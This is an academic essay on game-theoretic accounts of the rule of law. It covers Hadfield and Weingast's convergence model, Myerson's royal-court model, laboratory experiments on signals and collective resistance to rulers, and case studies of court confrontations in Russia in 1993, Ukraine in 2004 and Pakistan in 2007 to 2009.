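In 2012 Weingast returned to the problem with Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) reviewed their 2012 model and explained what it added to earlier work. Theories like McAdams's, they argued, show how law can coordinate people who already want to be coordinated, but a consistent dictator could do that too. They wanted to know why people would make sacrifices to punish a wrong done to somebody else, and whether the answer could explain law's features. They deliberately left police and prisons out of the model. Ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and California during the gold rush all had some kind of legal order without a specialised state force to impose it.

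The model has two buyers, A and B, and one seller. In each round, both buyers pay in advance for an order. The seller sometimes gets a chance to cut costs on one of the orders, and some of these shortcuts make the goods worthless to the buyer, depending on her circumstances. For example, a delivery that is two days late may stop work at a factory that keeps no spare parts but make little difference to one with a full warehouse. Neither the seller nor the other buyer knows enough about a buyer's business to tell what she would regard as a breach.

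Suppose the seller charges 10 for an order that costs him 6 to fill properly. He makes a profit of 4, or 10 if he cheats. With a discount factor of 0.8, losing one customer for a round costs him 3.2, which is less than the 6 he saves by cheating. Losing both costs him 6.4, slightly more than he saves. One buyer therefore can't deter him from cheating by withdrawing her cooperation, but both buyers together can.

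But the buyers face two obstacles to a joint boycott. The first is disagreement about what counts as cheating. A could complain whenever she felt cheated, but B couldn't check her complaint, and the seller can't avoid offending buyers if he can't predict what they'll object to. The second is that a boycott hurts the buyers too, because each would rather buy from a seller who sometimes cheats than not buy at all. A boycott also doesn't recover money already lost. If A was the victim, B hasn't lost anything, and in the model B doesn't care what happens to A.

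Hadfield and Weingast solve the first problem with a classification institution, a body that publicly labels conduct as punishable or not. They took the term from machine learning, where a classifier sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does with email. The institution could be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village. In each round, the buyers pay, the seller fills the orders, and both buyers see what he has done. If A thinks he has cheated her, she complains, and the institution announces whether he has. If it finds against him, both buyers are supposed to boycott him in the next round and then go back to buying, but the institution can't force them to.

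The answer to the second problem is that a boycott shows the others that a buyer still thinks the institution's labels protect her well enough to be worth defending. Only she knows whether she thinks so, and the others have to judge by what she does. If B keeps buying after the institution has found against the seller, A and the seller both conclude that B has given up on it. A then has no reason to boycott alone, so the seller can cheat both of them with impunity. B therefore boycotts on A's behalf, at a loss to herself, to keep her own protection. As in Weingast's repeated game, a seller who expects this doesn't commit breaches that the institution would condemn, and the buyers rarely if ever have to carry out the threat.

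### How much agreement is enough

B will help enforce the institution's labels in return for this protection only if it condemns enough of the things that she minds. Hadfield and Weingast use "convergence" to mean enough overlap between the institution's labels and a person's own judgments to make helping worthwhile. The overlap doesn't have to be complete, and a simplified example shows how much B needs.

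Suppose a buyer loses 3 by joining a boycott now. If the institution condemned every harm she minds, its protection would be worth 2 to her in each later round. It condemns only a share q of them, so the protection is worth 2q a round. With a discount factor of 0.8, all the later rounds together are worth 2q × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 8q. She should join if 8q is at least 3, which means q must be at least 0.375, so she can have reason to join even if the institution overlooks more than half of the harms she minds.

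The more she values the future, the less overlap she needs. If her discount factor were 0.9, later protection would be worth 18q and she would need a q of only about 0.17. If it were 0.5, later protection would be worth 2q at most, and she would stay out even if the institution agreed with her about everything. In the full model, a buyer also needs less overlap when the seller has more chances to cheat her or when each breach harms her more. A buyer will therefore put up with many rulings she thinks are wrong if the institution protects her from serious and frequent harm.

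Each buyer whose help is essential has to reach the threshold separately. Suppose the institution condemns 90 percent of what A objects to but only 30 percent of what B objects to. B stays out, the boycott fails, and A gains nothing. If the institution changed its rules so that the figures became 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B, the average would fall from 60 to 50 percent, but both buyers would join, and A would be better off even though she likes the new rules less. A court that tries to please most people most of the time may therefore fail if it neglects one group whose help it needs.

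Hadfield and Weingast call this requirement universality, but they acknowledge that it covers only the people whose help makes enforcement work. If there were five buyers and any three could deter the seller, the institution could ignore two of them. The same weakness allowed a stable American constitution to protect slavery, and adding a court doesn't remove it.

Each buyer must also expect the other to join. Let x be the probability that the other buyer will do her part, and suppose the protection is worthless unless she does. Its expected value is then 8qx, and a buyer who thinks the other has a 75 percent chance of joining needs a q of 0.5 instead of 0.375. This formula combines Law's argument about unpopular rulings with the idea of convergence. Suppose q is 0.5 and x is 0.75, so that 8qx is 3 and the buyer is only just willing to join. The institution then makes a ruling she dislikes,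 and everyone obeys it. She may lower q to 0.45, because the institution agrees with her less than she thought, and raise x to 0.9, because the others have proved reliable. Her support is then stronger than before, since 8qx has risen to 3.24. But if such rulings continue until q falls below 0.375, she will withdraw even if she is certain that the others will obey, because x can't exceed 1.

Hadfield and Weingast say that the buyers could equally be citizens and the seller a sovereign. In the earlier example, merchants called a levy confiscation and farmers thought it fair. A court that condemns the levy has to convince the farmers that it would also condemn soldiers quartered on their farms, and that the merchants would then help enforce that ruling. The farmers can keep their view of who should pay for coastal defence and still believe that the court was wrong about the levy.

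The assumption that buyers do not gain when the seller cheats somebody else fits rulers less well, because a ruler can share what he takes. If he offers the farmers 2 to stay out, for example, joining costs them 5 in all and they need a q of 0.625. A bigger bribe could push the required q above 1, which no court could achieve. Convergence therefore makes divide-and-rule more expensive for the ruler but does not prevent it.

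### What an enforcer must be able to predict

Legal philosophers have long tried to list the features that distinguish law from commands. Lon Fuller listed eight in 1964, including that rules should be general, public, clear, fairly stable and not retroactive. Fuller thought that officials had to observe these principles if they wanted to govern people by rules at all. Hadfield and Weingast arrived at a similar list by asking what a buyer would have to predict before she gave up a round of trade to enforce a ruling.

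Everyone has to know what the institution has decided, so its labels must be public, and they must also be clear. If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of reading a ruling correctly, two people will both read it correctly 81 percent of the time, but ten will all do so only about 35 percent of the time. A person deciding alone might accept a 10 percent chance of error, but a group that has to act together can tolerate much less, because each member also has to predict how the others will read the ruling and how they expect her to read it.

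Even carefully drafted rules leave doubtful cases, and if two bodies resolved them differently, the buyers would again have no common standard to act on. One authority must therefore have the final say. It doesn't have to be wise, as long as everyone knows that everyone else will follow its decisions. In medieval Iceland, an official called the Law Speaker could fill this role.

Because the buyer gives something up now in return for protection later, she also cares about stability. Suppose that in each round there is a 25 percent chance that somebody rewrites the rules and leaves her with no protection. This reduces her effective discount factor from 0.8 to 0.6, and later protection is worth only 3q. She would now join only if the institution agreed with her about everything. A 10 percent chance would raise the overlap she needs to about 58 percent. This is one reason for a court to be cautious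 about overturning its earlier decisions, even those it now thinks mistaken.

No rulebook can cover every future dispute. A buyer about to try a new production method may be the only person who can foresee the problems it will cause. To guess how the institution would treat them, she has to reason from its past rulings. She can do that with a ruling that a seller must warn customers before changing a delivery date, but not with one that only finds that "the seller wronged A on Tuesday". The labels therefore have to be general, or at least possible to generalise from, and later decisions have to follow from them.

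She must also be able to make this prediction without knowing who will hear the case. If the outcome depended on which judge owes money to the seller, she and everyone whose help she needs would have to investigate the judges' debts. Neutral and impersonal reasoning removes that source of doubt. If a new kind of dispute arises, she needs a chance to explain her unusual circumstances, and the others need to hear the institution's reasons so they can update their predictions. This is the case for hearings that are open to evidence and argument, and for judgments that give reasons.

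On this account, a fair hearing is useful even to people who don't care about fairness, because it helps hold together the group that enforces the ruling. A government that relied entirely on its own police would need these features less. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that many foreign-aid projects to build the rule of law failed because they trained judges and police without changing what ordinary people expected of one another.

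The derivation assumes from the start that everyone can work out the same label for any act, so it can't also prove that a real court could make this possible. As an existence proof, it shows that such an order could hold together, but not how one begins or how often one should appear. The model also fits a country where people ignore every ruling, because no one gains by boycotting alone. The legal scholar Eric Posner raised a similar doubt about this whole family of models in *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, a review of McAdams's later book. He observed that game theory is good at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational behaviour but less good at showing that rational people will cooperate.

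### Other reasons why a ruler might obey

Law's audience is the general public, but most rulers depend more directly on a much smaller group. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, made the ruler's own backers the audience. In his model, the ruler of an island collects its revenue until a challenger defeats him. A leader needs captains to win battles, and they fight because he promises to pay them afterwards. The captains know he will be tempted to break this promise once he has won, so he can attract them only if something would punish him for cheating.

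An absolute ruler, in Myerson's sense, deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain leaves, but the others never hear about it. Myerson contrasts him with a ruler who gathers his captains in a royal court, where they see one another regularly. A single complaint there can turn all of them against him, and even an unexplained absence may alert the rest.

Myerson's formulas show how much a court can matter. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year, pays ten captains 4.5 each, and faces on average one challenger a year, who also has ten captains. He discounts the future at 5 percent a year, and larger forces have a moderate advantage in battle. If he pays everyone, his position is worth 100. If he secretly cheats one captain, his chance of winning the next battle falls only from 50 to about 46 percent, and the money he saves raises the value of his position to about 101. He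 would therefore cheat, and captains who foresee this won't trust him. If the captains meet at court, he loses the support of all ten by cheating one. He could then keep all the revenue until the next challenger defeated him, but that is worth only about 95, so he pays. The ruler therefore gains from a court that could bring him down, because it makes his promises to the captains believable.

As in Law's theory, people act together when a breach becomes public, but here the public is only ten people. Myerson cites the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that how long an autocratic regime lasts may depend mainly on how vulnerable the leader is to his inner circle. If so, a judge who wants a ruling obeyed might do better to persuade a few generals than millions of citizens. The generals would be protecting their own rewards, however, and nothing in the model gives them a reason to defend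 a newspaper or a religious minority. They would therefore enforce rulings only from a court that condemned what they themselves object to.

A ruler also needs officials to carry out his orders, and they have to think about who will be in charge later. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech modelled this concern in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (2018). A government announces that it will break the constitution. Officials decide whether to cooperate, and the government sees how many refuse before it goes ahead or backs down. If it goes ahead, it can punish those who refused, but if it returns to legality or a lawful government replaces it, the law forbids punishing them.

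Suppose an official would lose 10 if the government punished her for refusing to take part in something illegal, and would give up 2 to avoid taking part. She should refuse if she thinks the law has more than an 80 percent chance of prevailing before the punishment arrives. If most officials think so, the government can't carry out its plan and the law does prevail. If most think the chance is lower, they cooperate, and the violation is more likely to last. Two countries with identical constitutions could therefore have very different outcomes. Naqvi and colleagues use this to distinguish consolidated democracies, whose citizens expect them to survive, from transient ones. They cite the American military code of conduct, which obliges soldiers to carry out only lawful orders, as an example of the protection they have in mind.

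These officials don't have to organise a protest or agree about politics, but they do have to know which orders are unlawful. The model assumes that any violation is obvious, which may not be true in practice. With a court ruling, a nervous official could have an answer and something to show a future investigator, and she would know that her colleagues had the same answer. A ruling might therefore help officials resist unlawful orders without any public protest.

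Some rulings may not depend on a public response. In *Judicial Review as a Limit on Government Domination*, Hall (2016) proposed what he called an acquittal theory of judicial power. Courts can thwart a majority's will by relieving people of government punishment, but they cannot impose sanctions by themselves. Suppose a government prosecutes an editor under a new censorship law. If the judge finds the law unconstitutional and acquits her, little more needs to be done. If the court instead orders the government to reopen a newspaper it has closed, officials must unlock the building, return the presses and stop harassing the staff, and a government that dislikes the order can delay each step.

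The difference is one of degree, since even an acquittal depends on a jailer opening the cell, but it affects what counts as evidence for Law's theory. A government that accepts an acquittal may fear the public, or it may have no convenient way to punish someone without the courts. Better evidence comes from cases in which a court orders a ruler to do something that is against his interests and that only he and his officials can do.

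## Laboratory tests of signals and resistance, 2003 to 2022

Historical records rarely show what people expected of one another before they acted. Experimenters can set each person's payoffs, control who hears which message and repeat the same situation hundreds of times. They can't reproduce a general strike or a prison sentence, but they can test whether a message that no one can enforce changes behaviour when people's interests conflict, and whether anyone will resist a ruler who has bribed them.

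### A spinner, a lottery winner and a quiz winner

McAdams and Nadler studied messages in Hawk-Dove, a game in which two people claim the same thing. In their version, if one player insisted and the other gave way, the first got $2 and the second got nothing. Each player got $1 if both gave way and lost $1 if both insisted. A player could therefore expect to do better by giving way if she thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to insist.

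In sessions of 10 to 14, 103 undergraduates played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous partner. In some sessions they received no message. In the others, a message before each round recommended that one player in each pair insist and the other give way. The message came from a spinner visible to everyone, from a student who had won a lottery, or from a student who had done best on a quiz about a recent state primary election. The experimenters privately told these students what to write on the blackboard, so that all three sources gave the same recommendations in the same order. They also told the players they could ignore the messages.

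Without a message, 51 percent of players' choices matched the one it would have recommended, about what chance would produce. The share was 65 percent when the message came from the spinner, 74 percent with the lottery winner and 76 percent with the quiz winner. The spinner, which was obviously random, raised the share by 14 percentage points, more than half of the 25-point increase with the quiz winner. If partners chose independently, an increase from 51 to 76 percent would raise the chance that a pair reached the recommended outcome from 26 to 58 percent.

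Players were more willing overall to follow a recommendation to give way than one to insist, but the messages influenced both groups about equally. Both effects matter for a court, because the loser of a case benefits from giving way only if she expects the winner to insist. Since most players followed the messages, their partners usually did better by following them too.

Choosing the speaker on merit made less difference. The quiz winner had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the two-point gap between the quiz winner and the lottery winner could easily have been chance. A good score on a political quiz is also a weak substitute for the standing of a supreme court, so we can't conclude that legitimacy hardly matters. There were only two sessions of each kind, and the statistical tests did not account for players in the same session influencing one another, so the results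 are probably less certain than they look.

Afterwards, players rated the fairness of their partners' choices on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 5.3 to choices that followed the message and 4.5 to those that did not. They particularly resented partners who insisted when the message was for them to give way. McAdams and Nadler suggest that people feel obliged to do what a conspicuous signal leads others to expect of them. If so, a court may gain some of its legitimacy by coordinating people, instead of needing all of it beforehand.

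### When an outcome favours one side

Focal points worked less well in other experiments. In 2008 the economists Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported that even minute differences in payoffs could cause large coordination failures. In Schelling's New York puzzle, for example, Grand Central's fame might no longer be enough to bring two people together if one got an extra dollar for meeting there and the other got an extra dollar for meeting at the public library. Each would have to guess whether the other would choose the more famous place or the extra dollar.

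A 2018 experiment by Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal found that even explicit recommendations failed when payoffs were very unequal, because the people asked to accept the worse outcome resisted (described in Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen, 2020, *Does the threat of overthrow discipline the elites?*).

McAdams and Nadler's messages worked even though they recommended $2 for one player and nothing for the other, possibly because players changed roles at random. A player who gave way in one round could expect a message in her favour soon, as in the earlier experiment with alternating recommendations.

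### Playing Weingast's game

*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) found that messages between citizens helped against divide-and-rule even when people played only a single round of Weingast's game together, where messages should not help if citizens care only about money. Rulers left both citizens alone 7 percent of the time when the citizens could not communicate, and 25 to 37 percent of the time when they could say whether they intended to resist. Rigdon and Smith repeated the experiment in a 2010 working paper and also found that messages reduced transgressions. Their additional tests supported the explanation that some people will pay to defeat an unfair ruler.

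Cason and Mui's later experiment added repeated play. The data cover 522 students at Purdue University in Indiana and Monash University in Australia, including 144 from the 2007 study. In each group of three, one student played the ruler, who got 6 for restraint, 8 for successful divide-and-rule, 12 for successfully harming both citizens, and nothing if both resisted. The instructions used neutral labels and did not mention rulers or rights.

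Some students changed partners every round. Others stayed together for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8, which takes eight rounds on average. In some sessions of each kind, after seeing what the ruler had done, the two citizens could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. The table shows session averages for the rounds after the first 20. Joint resistance is the share of divide-and-rule attempts that both citizens resisted.

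| How long partners stayed together | Transgression, no messages | Transgression, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die came up 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Rulers soon learned not to attack both citizens. Nearly half of such attacks came in the first ten rounds, and the citizens defeated 69 percent of those. At that rate, attacking both earned a ruler 3.7 on average, compared with 6 for restraint. After the tenth round, more than 95 percent of transgressions were divide-and-rule.

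Rulers usually gained from divide-and-rule. In a single round, a ruler gains on average by trying it if the chance of joint resistance is below 25 percent, because a 75 percent chance of earning 8 is worth the same as the 6 he earns by not trying. Only one average in the table is above 25 percent, which helps explain why messages reduced transgressions without ending them. The threshold also means that resistance doesn't have to be certain to deter a ruler.

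Repeated play, which is central to Weingast's own answer, reduced transgressions less than his model might suggest. Without messages, it clearly reduced them only when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds. Messages between strangers who played a single round reduced transgressions about as much. Results also varied greatly between sessions with identical rules, as one might expect in a game with several equilibria. In the 50-round games with messages, rulers transgressed in 10 percent of rounds in one session and 94 percent in another.

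Joint resistance was most common near the start of a relationship. In the games that allowed messages and ended on a die roll, citizens jointly resisted 33 percent of divide-and-rule attempts in the first three rounds and 16 percent later. Where early resistance succeeded, rulers often stopped transgressing, so the later attempts came disproportionately from groups in which the citizens had given up. A similar bias could affect historical evidence. If rulers mostly transgress where they expect no resistance, a record of unopposed transgressions is weak evidence of what would happen elsewhere.

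The stakes were small, since most American subjects earned $25 to $40 and nobody risked arrest. A single student also played the part of each "group" of citizens. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced every individual decision-maker with a group and found the same rates of resistance and divide-and-rule. Messages again helped to restrain rulers. These findings make it less likely that the earlier results depended on people deciding alone, but a small group making one joint decision is still much easier to coordinate than a scattered public.

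### Retaliation against a bribed citizen who resists

Cason and Mui expected rulers to turn on bribed citizens who resisted. They looked for this in eight-round games in which the ruler transgressed at least six times. In nine of these games, the ruler began with divide-and-rule and only the bribed citizen resisted, and in eight of them he then made that citizen the new victim. In another 13 games, both citizens resisted his first attempt, and he turned on the bribed one in 10.

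The payoffs show why this threat is so effective. A citizen who always accepts the bribe gets 9 per round. If she resists and the ruler gives up for good, she gets 7 once and 8 from then on. If she resists, becomes the victim and gets no help, she may get 2 in every later round. Someone who cares only about money therefore loses even if her resistance succeeds, as long as the ruler would otherwise have kept paying her. Weingast's equilibrium avoids this problem because the ruler in it harms both groups after either one has acquiesced.

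The ruler did not always retaliate. The figures of eight in nine and 10 in 13 overstate how often he did so overall, because they come only from games in which he transgressed in most rounds. Cason and Mui identified 30 eight-round games in which the ruler tried divide-and-rule but later settled into restraint. The bribed citizen had resisted in 26 of them. Across all the repeated games, her resistance made the ruler more likely to turn on her, but also more likely to stop transgressing. Resisting was risky because she did not know how the ruler would respond and had not yet seen whether the other citizen would help her in return.

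Cason and Mui then ran six sessions of eight-round games without messages, in which they made retaliation impossible by shuffling the citizens' labels every round so the ruler could not tell which of them had resisted. Bribed citizens resisted 30 percent of the time, up from 13 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 percent. Resistance is worthwhile for the victim only if the bribed citizen has more than a one-in-six chance of joining her, so the change also made it worthwhile for her to resist.

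Fear of retaliation may not explain all of this increase. Once the labels changed every round, a ruler could not keep bribing the same person, so a citizen who received the bribe in one round had an even chance of being the next victim. If the ruler used divide-and-rule in every round, she would average 5.5 a round, compared with 8 if the ruler was restrained. The shuffling gave even selfish citizens a stronger reason to want the ruler restrained. Outside the laboratory, a secret ballot or a large crowd can hide who resisted, but a ruler can usually still tell groups such as farmers and merchants apart.

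### Promises between citizens and verdicts from outside

The messages in Cason and Mui's later experiment were simple statements of intent, which the sender was free to break. Across all the sessions with messages, there were 2,312 attempts at divide-and-rule. The results depended heavily on which citizen promised to resist:

| Who said they would resist | Attempts | Both resisted |
|---|---|---|
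| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the bribed citizen | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

In almost half of all attempts, only the victim promised to resist, and these appeals nearly always failed. A promise from the bribed citizen was much more informative, because it showed that she might give up money to defeat the ruler. The messages also made it less common for one citizen to resist alone, since a victim who received no promise could stay out and save the cost.

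A court can rule that the ruler has wronged the merchants, but its ruling can't show whether the farmers will give up their bribe to help them. In this respect a ruling is closer to the victim's appeal, although a court has less obvious reason to complain. A ruling may reassure farmers who already want the ruler defeated, but Cason and Mui's results give little reason to think it would persuade those who would rather keep the money.

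An experiment by Tyran and Feld, which McAdams and Nadler describe, also suggests that the source of a message matters. Groups of three decided how much to contribute to a common fund. A rule imposed a deduction on those who withheld money, but it was too small to make contributing profitable. When the group had voted for the rule, people contributed about three times as much as when the experimenters imposed it or when there was no rule. McAdams and Nadler argue that contributions rose because voting for the rule revealed an intention to contribute, which an outside authority's announcement can't do.

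Outside announcements may have more effect when everybody wants the same result, as when a ruler has harmed both citizens. McAdams and Nadler also describe an experiment by Bohnet and Cooter with a game like the stag hunt. The experimenters raised the payoff for the safe but inferior choice by 20 cents, but added a 10 percent chance of a 200-cent "punishment" for choosing it. The two changes cancelled out on average, yet more people made the choice that was best for the group. Some may have done so because they disliked the risk of losing 200 cents.

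None of these experiments includes a third-party verdict in Weingast's game. The citizens in Cason and Mui's experiments saw exactly what the ruler had done and how much each of them lost, so they didn't need a court to uncover the act or decide whether it was a transgression. A closer test would give the two citizens different and incomplete information about the act, and have a third person announce whether the ruler had broken a rule. Experimenters could make the same announcement publicly in some sessions and privately to each citizen in others. If public announcements produced more joint resistance, that would be evidence that common knowledge matters apart from the information announced.

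Whether the ruler can see the message would also matter. In the later experiment, the ruler could not see what citizens told each other. In the 2007 study, some rulers could, and they used the messages to choose whom to harm, while citizens changed what they said. A ruler also hears a court's ruling, but a ruling identifies the offence, not the people who are ready to resist. It could therefore be safer for citizens than an intercepted promise, though the judges who sign it may become targets.

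### Whether elites respond to the threat of overthrow

Self-enforcing limits also require the ruler to foresee resistance. If he holds back only after people have resisted him, they have to resist at least once. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues tested whether people in privileged positions become more generous when others can remove them. Their 378 subjects, mostly students in Bonn, played in groups of six for at least 50 rounds. A lottery ranked the members of each group. In every round they met in pairs, and if one claimed a prize while the other conceded it, the claimer got 10 and the other got 1. Otherwise both got nothing. The computer recommended that the higher-ranked player claim.

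In half the groups, players could overthrow this order. If all three pairs failed to coordinate in the same round, a new lottery reassigned the ranks. In some groups, players could also share their winnings after each round, so those at the top could try to buy support for the existing order. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues expected top-ranked players to share more when they could lose their positions.

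Average transfers were almost the same without the threat of overthrow (2.0) as with it (2.1). At least one overthrow occurred in 14 of the 15 groups that had both transfers and the threat. Players who began in the top three ranks earned 3.6 a round when overthrow was possible and 4.6 when it was not. Those who began at the bottom did not gain significantly when overthrow was possible.

Six of these 15 groups had no overthrows in the second half of the game. Their high-ranking players gave away 2.5 a round, compared with 1.4 in the other nine groups, yet earned more (5.0 compared with 3.3). They don't seem to have learned generosity from their predecessors' fate, because they had already been more generous in the first half. Repeated lotteries had happened to put generous people at the top.

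This is evidence against relying on a ruler's foresight, but the game had three top players rather than a single ruler. Each decided separately how much to share, while an overthrow threatened all three, so each had some reason to let the others do the sharing. An overthrow was also an unreliable punishment. The bottom three could cause one without help only when each of them met someone from the top three, which happened in 40 percent of rounds on average. Complete failures to coordinate also sometimes happened by accident, even in groups where they didn't change the ranks.

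Cason and Mui's rulers had clearer warnings because they saw exactly who had resisted, and they were more likely to stop when a bribed citizen resisted. The two experiments suggest that people in power may respond more to resistance they have faced than to resistance they could have foreseen. If that holds for governments, a new court may find it hard to secure obedience through the possibility of public anger alone, and a ruler may have to see the public defend one ruling before he takes the next seriously.

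## Rulings that did and did not rally the public, 1993 to 2026

Real confrontations between courts and rulers are messier than a laboratory game, but the order of events can show how much a ruling could have contributed to public resistance. A ruling can't have started protests that were already under way. It also matters who could make it hard for a ruler to defy the court, since a ruler may ignore a hundred thousand marchers but not the loss of the army.

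### Russia, 1993

By September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament had been fighting for months over who would govern. At eight in the evening on 21 September, Yeltsin announced on television that he was dissolving parliament by decree, which the constitution gave him no power to do. The Constitutional Court met about two hours later and ruled, by nine votes to four, that the decree was unconstitutional and gave grounds for removing him from office. *La Cour Constitutionnelle de La Fédération de Russie et Les Événements d'octobre* (Gazier, 2016) recounts the meeting from its official record. Two of the four dissenters agreed that the decree broke the constitution in strict law, but thought the political deadlock left no better way out. The next day, parliament declared Yeltsin removed and put the vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, in his place.

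Yeltsin's breach was plain and the court ruled promptly and publicly, but the ruling failed to unite the country against him, partly because many Russians agreed with what he had done. He had won majority support in a referendum that April, according to Riddle's *Russia's Lost Guardian*, and the Russian state news agency TASS cites a 1993 survey in which 50 percent backed the dissolution. People who wanted parliament gone had little reason to enforce a ruling that protected it. The court also looked partisan. Its chairman, Valery Zorkin, had repeatedly criticised Yeltsin in the media, and by 1993 the court was openly leaning towards parliament.

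The ruling gave people little guidance about what to do next. Its reasoning ran to about ten lines and relied on two articles of the constitution. One set out no procedure for removing a president, and the other required parliament to start the process, which it had not officially done. From the next day Zorkin also tried to mediate. He proposed early elections for both president and parliament, and later proposed cancelling everything either side had done since 21 September. This was a reasonable attempt to prevent bloodshed, but it made the ruling harder to treat as something everyone should defend.

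The army's leaders decided on 22 September to stay neutral. In a survey three days later, 62 percent of urban residents and 80 percent of the servicemen among them wanted the army to stay out of the conflict, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995). On 3 October supporters of parliament broke through police lines, stormed the mayor's office and attacked the television centre. The generals still hesitated because they were unsure whether Yeltsin would win and whether their troops would obey, and some sympathised with parliament.

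That evening the economic reformer Yegor Gaidar appealed to Muscovites to come out for Yeltsin, and a crowd promptly began to gather (Carnegie Endowment 2003). The Institute for National Strategic Studies explains the appeal as an attempt to show the generals that Yeltsin had popular support. The army stormed the parliament building the next day, and the official death toll was 150. The crowd may not have been what persuaded the generals, since Yeltsin also went to the defence ministry in person to press them. But if any public signal helped to coordinate them, it came from Yeltsin's side.

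Zorkin resigned under pressure on 6 October, and Yeltsin suspended the court the next day. Yeltsin's chief of staff later said that he had held a decree abolishing the court and tore it up in return for the resignation. When the court reopened in 1995, it had six more judges, a new appointment process in which the president proposed the candidates, and no power to rule on whether a president's conduct was grounds for removal. Gazier attributes the court's later caution towards presidents at least partly to these changes. "Past experience shows that society turned out to be unable to defend the court," Zorkin told The Moscow Times (*Court Joins War of Reason Over Force*).

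### Ukraine, 2004

In Ukraine in 2004, mass protests began before the Supreme Court ruled. Prime Minister Viktor Yanukovych, whom outgoing President Leonid Kuchma supported, faced opposition leader Viktor Yushchenko in the presidential run-off of 21 November. Three days later, the election commission declared Yanukovych the winner by 49.5 to 46.6 percent. Hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Kyiv to protest against fraud, according to the international observers' *Ukraine Final Report*. The court first barred the commission from publishing the result, which blocked the inauguration. After five days of televised hearings, it ruled on 3 December that nobody could establish how people had voted, and ordered a repeat of the run-off on 26 December. The commission complied the next day.

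The security forces had begun to divide well before then. By 25 November, five senior officers of the security service had publicly urged their colleagues not to obey illegal orders, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Security Forces Begin to Defect to Viktor Yushchenko*. Binnendijk and Marovic (2006) report in *Power and Persuasion* that a retired air force general, Volodymyr Antonets, had quietly spent almost two years building contacts among serving officers through teams of former colleagues, and that mid-level officers agreed not to use force against protesters. When interior ministry troops outside Kyiv received orders to mobilise on the night of 28 November, the army's chief of staff threatened to place unarmed soldiers between them and the crowd, and there was no crackdown.

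Opposition politicians also met police commanders and told them that Kuchma's side would lose and that officers who broke the law would be held to account. Naqvi and colleagues modelled this calculation, in which an official considers who will be in charge later. One politician recalled that such contacts "produced no result before the people went out in the streets". Much of this account comes from opposition organisers, who may overrate their own part, but a Western diplomat who also tried to stop the crackdown thought the army's call mattered more than his own efforts.

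The ruling probably helped to end the crisis, though it did not start the protests or win over the army. On 1 December, before the court ruled, both candidates and Kuchma signed an agreement to abide by the ruling, refrain from force and change the constitution to move some powers from the president to parliament. Several outcomes were still possible. The commission had declared Yanukovych the winner, Yushchenko claimed victory, and government lawyers wanted a completely new election, which the court rejected, as RFE/RL reported. The court picked one outcome and set a date. Its role resembled that of the mediator in Schelling's puzzle about the lost money, whose suggestion worked because both men preferred agreement to getting nothing. In Ukraine, failing to agree could have been much worse, because some governors in the east had begun to discuss autonomy.

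Yushchenko didn't trust that the ruling would be enforced without public pressure. According to the Sun Journal (2004), he asked his supporters to stay in the square after it. Law's theory implies that obedience to such a ruling should have strengthened the court. But *Fragmentation? Defection? Legitimacy?* (Trochev, 2013), which compares Ukraine with Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, finds that the incoming governments put pressure on the courts and weakened them. Supreme courts in all three countries had cancelled rigged elections between 2003 and 2005. The crowds had been defending an election result more than a court, and voters did not seem to resist when the new governments weakened the courts.

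### Pakistan, 2007 to 2009

In Pakistan the transgression was against the court itself. General Pervez Musharraf, the president and army chief, suspended Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry in March 2007. Lawyers protested in large numbers and faced batons, tear gas and bullets, according to MERIP's *Struggling for the Rule of Law* (2009). Pakistan had about 80,000 lawyers, according to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016). They could act together unusually easily because they belonged to bar associations, met at the same courthouses every working day and could see which colleagues had joined a boycott.

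On 20 July the Supreme Court restored Chaudhry to office, and Musharraf accepted it. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict credits four months of protest with this outcome. The protests could have made Musharraf afraid to defy the judges, or made the judges brave enough to rule against him.

The second confrontation went very differently. On 3 November, while the Supreme Court was considering whether he could be president and still command the army, Musharraf suspended the constitution and declared a state of emergency. Seven of the court's judges declared the emergency illegal the same day and ordered officials and soldiers not to carry it out. The army enforced it anyway, and Musharraf removed the judges who would not swear a new oath. On 5 November police raided the High Court in Lahore. One lawyer told Human Rights Watch, in an account included in *Destroying Legality*, that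 they beat everyone they arrested.

The court, the ruler and the protest movement were the same as in July, but Musharraf had more to lose by obeying. In July he had to put up with a judge he disliked, while in November he might have lost the presidency. The threat of public resistance protects a ruling only if defying it would hurt the ruler more than obeying it. The soldiers who might have made defiance more damaging for Musharraf were under his command.

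Opposition parties won the February 2008 election, but Chaudhry and many other judges were still barred from the bench in May, when lawyers announced a march on the capital, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Musharraf resigned in August. His successor, Asif Ali Zardari, also delayed the judges' return. In March 2009 the opposition leader Nawaz Sharif, whom the Supreme Court had just barred from office, joined a second march. Before the marchers reached Islamabad, the government promised to restore Chaudhry.

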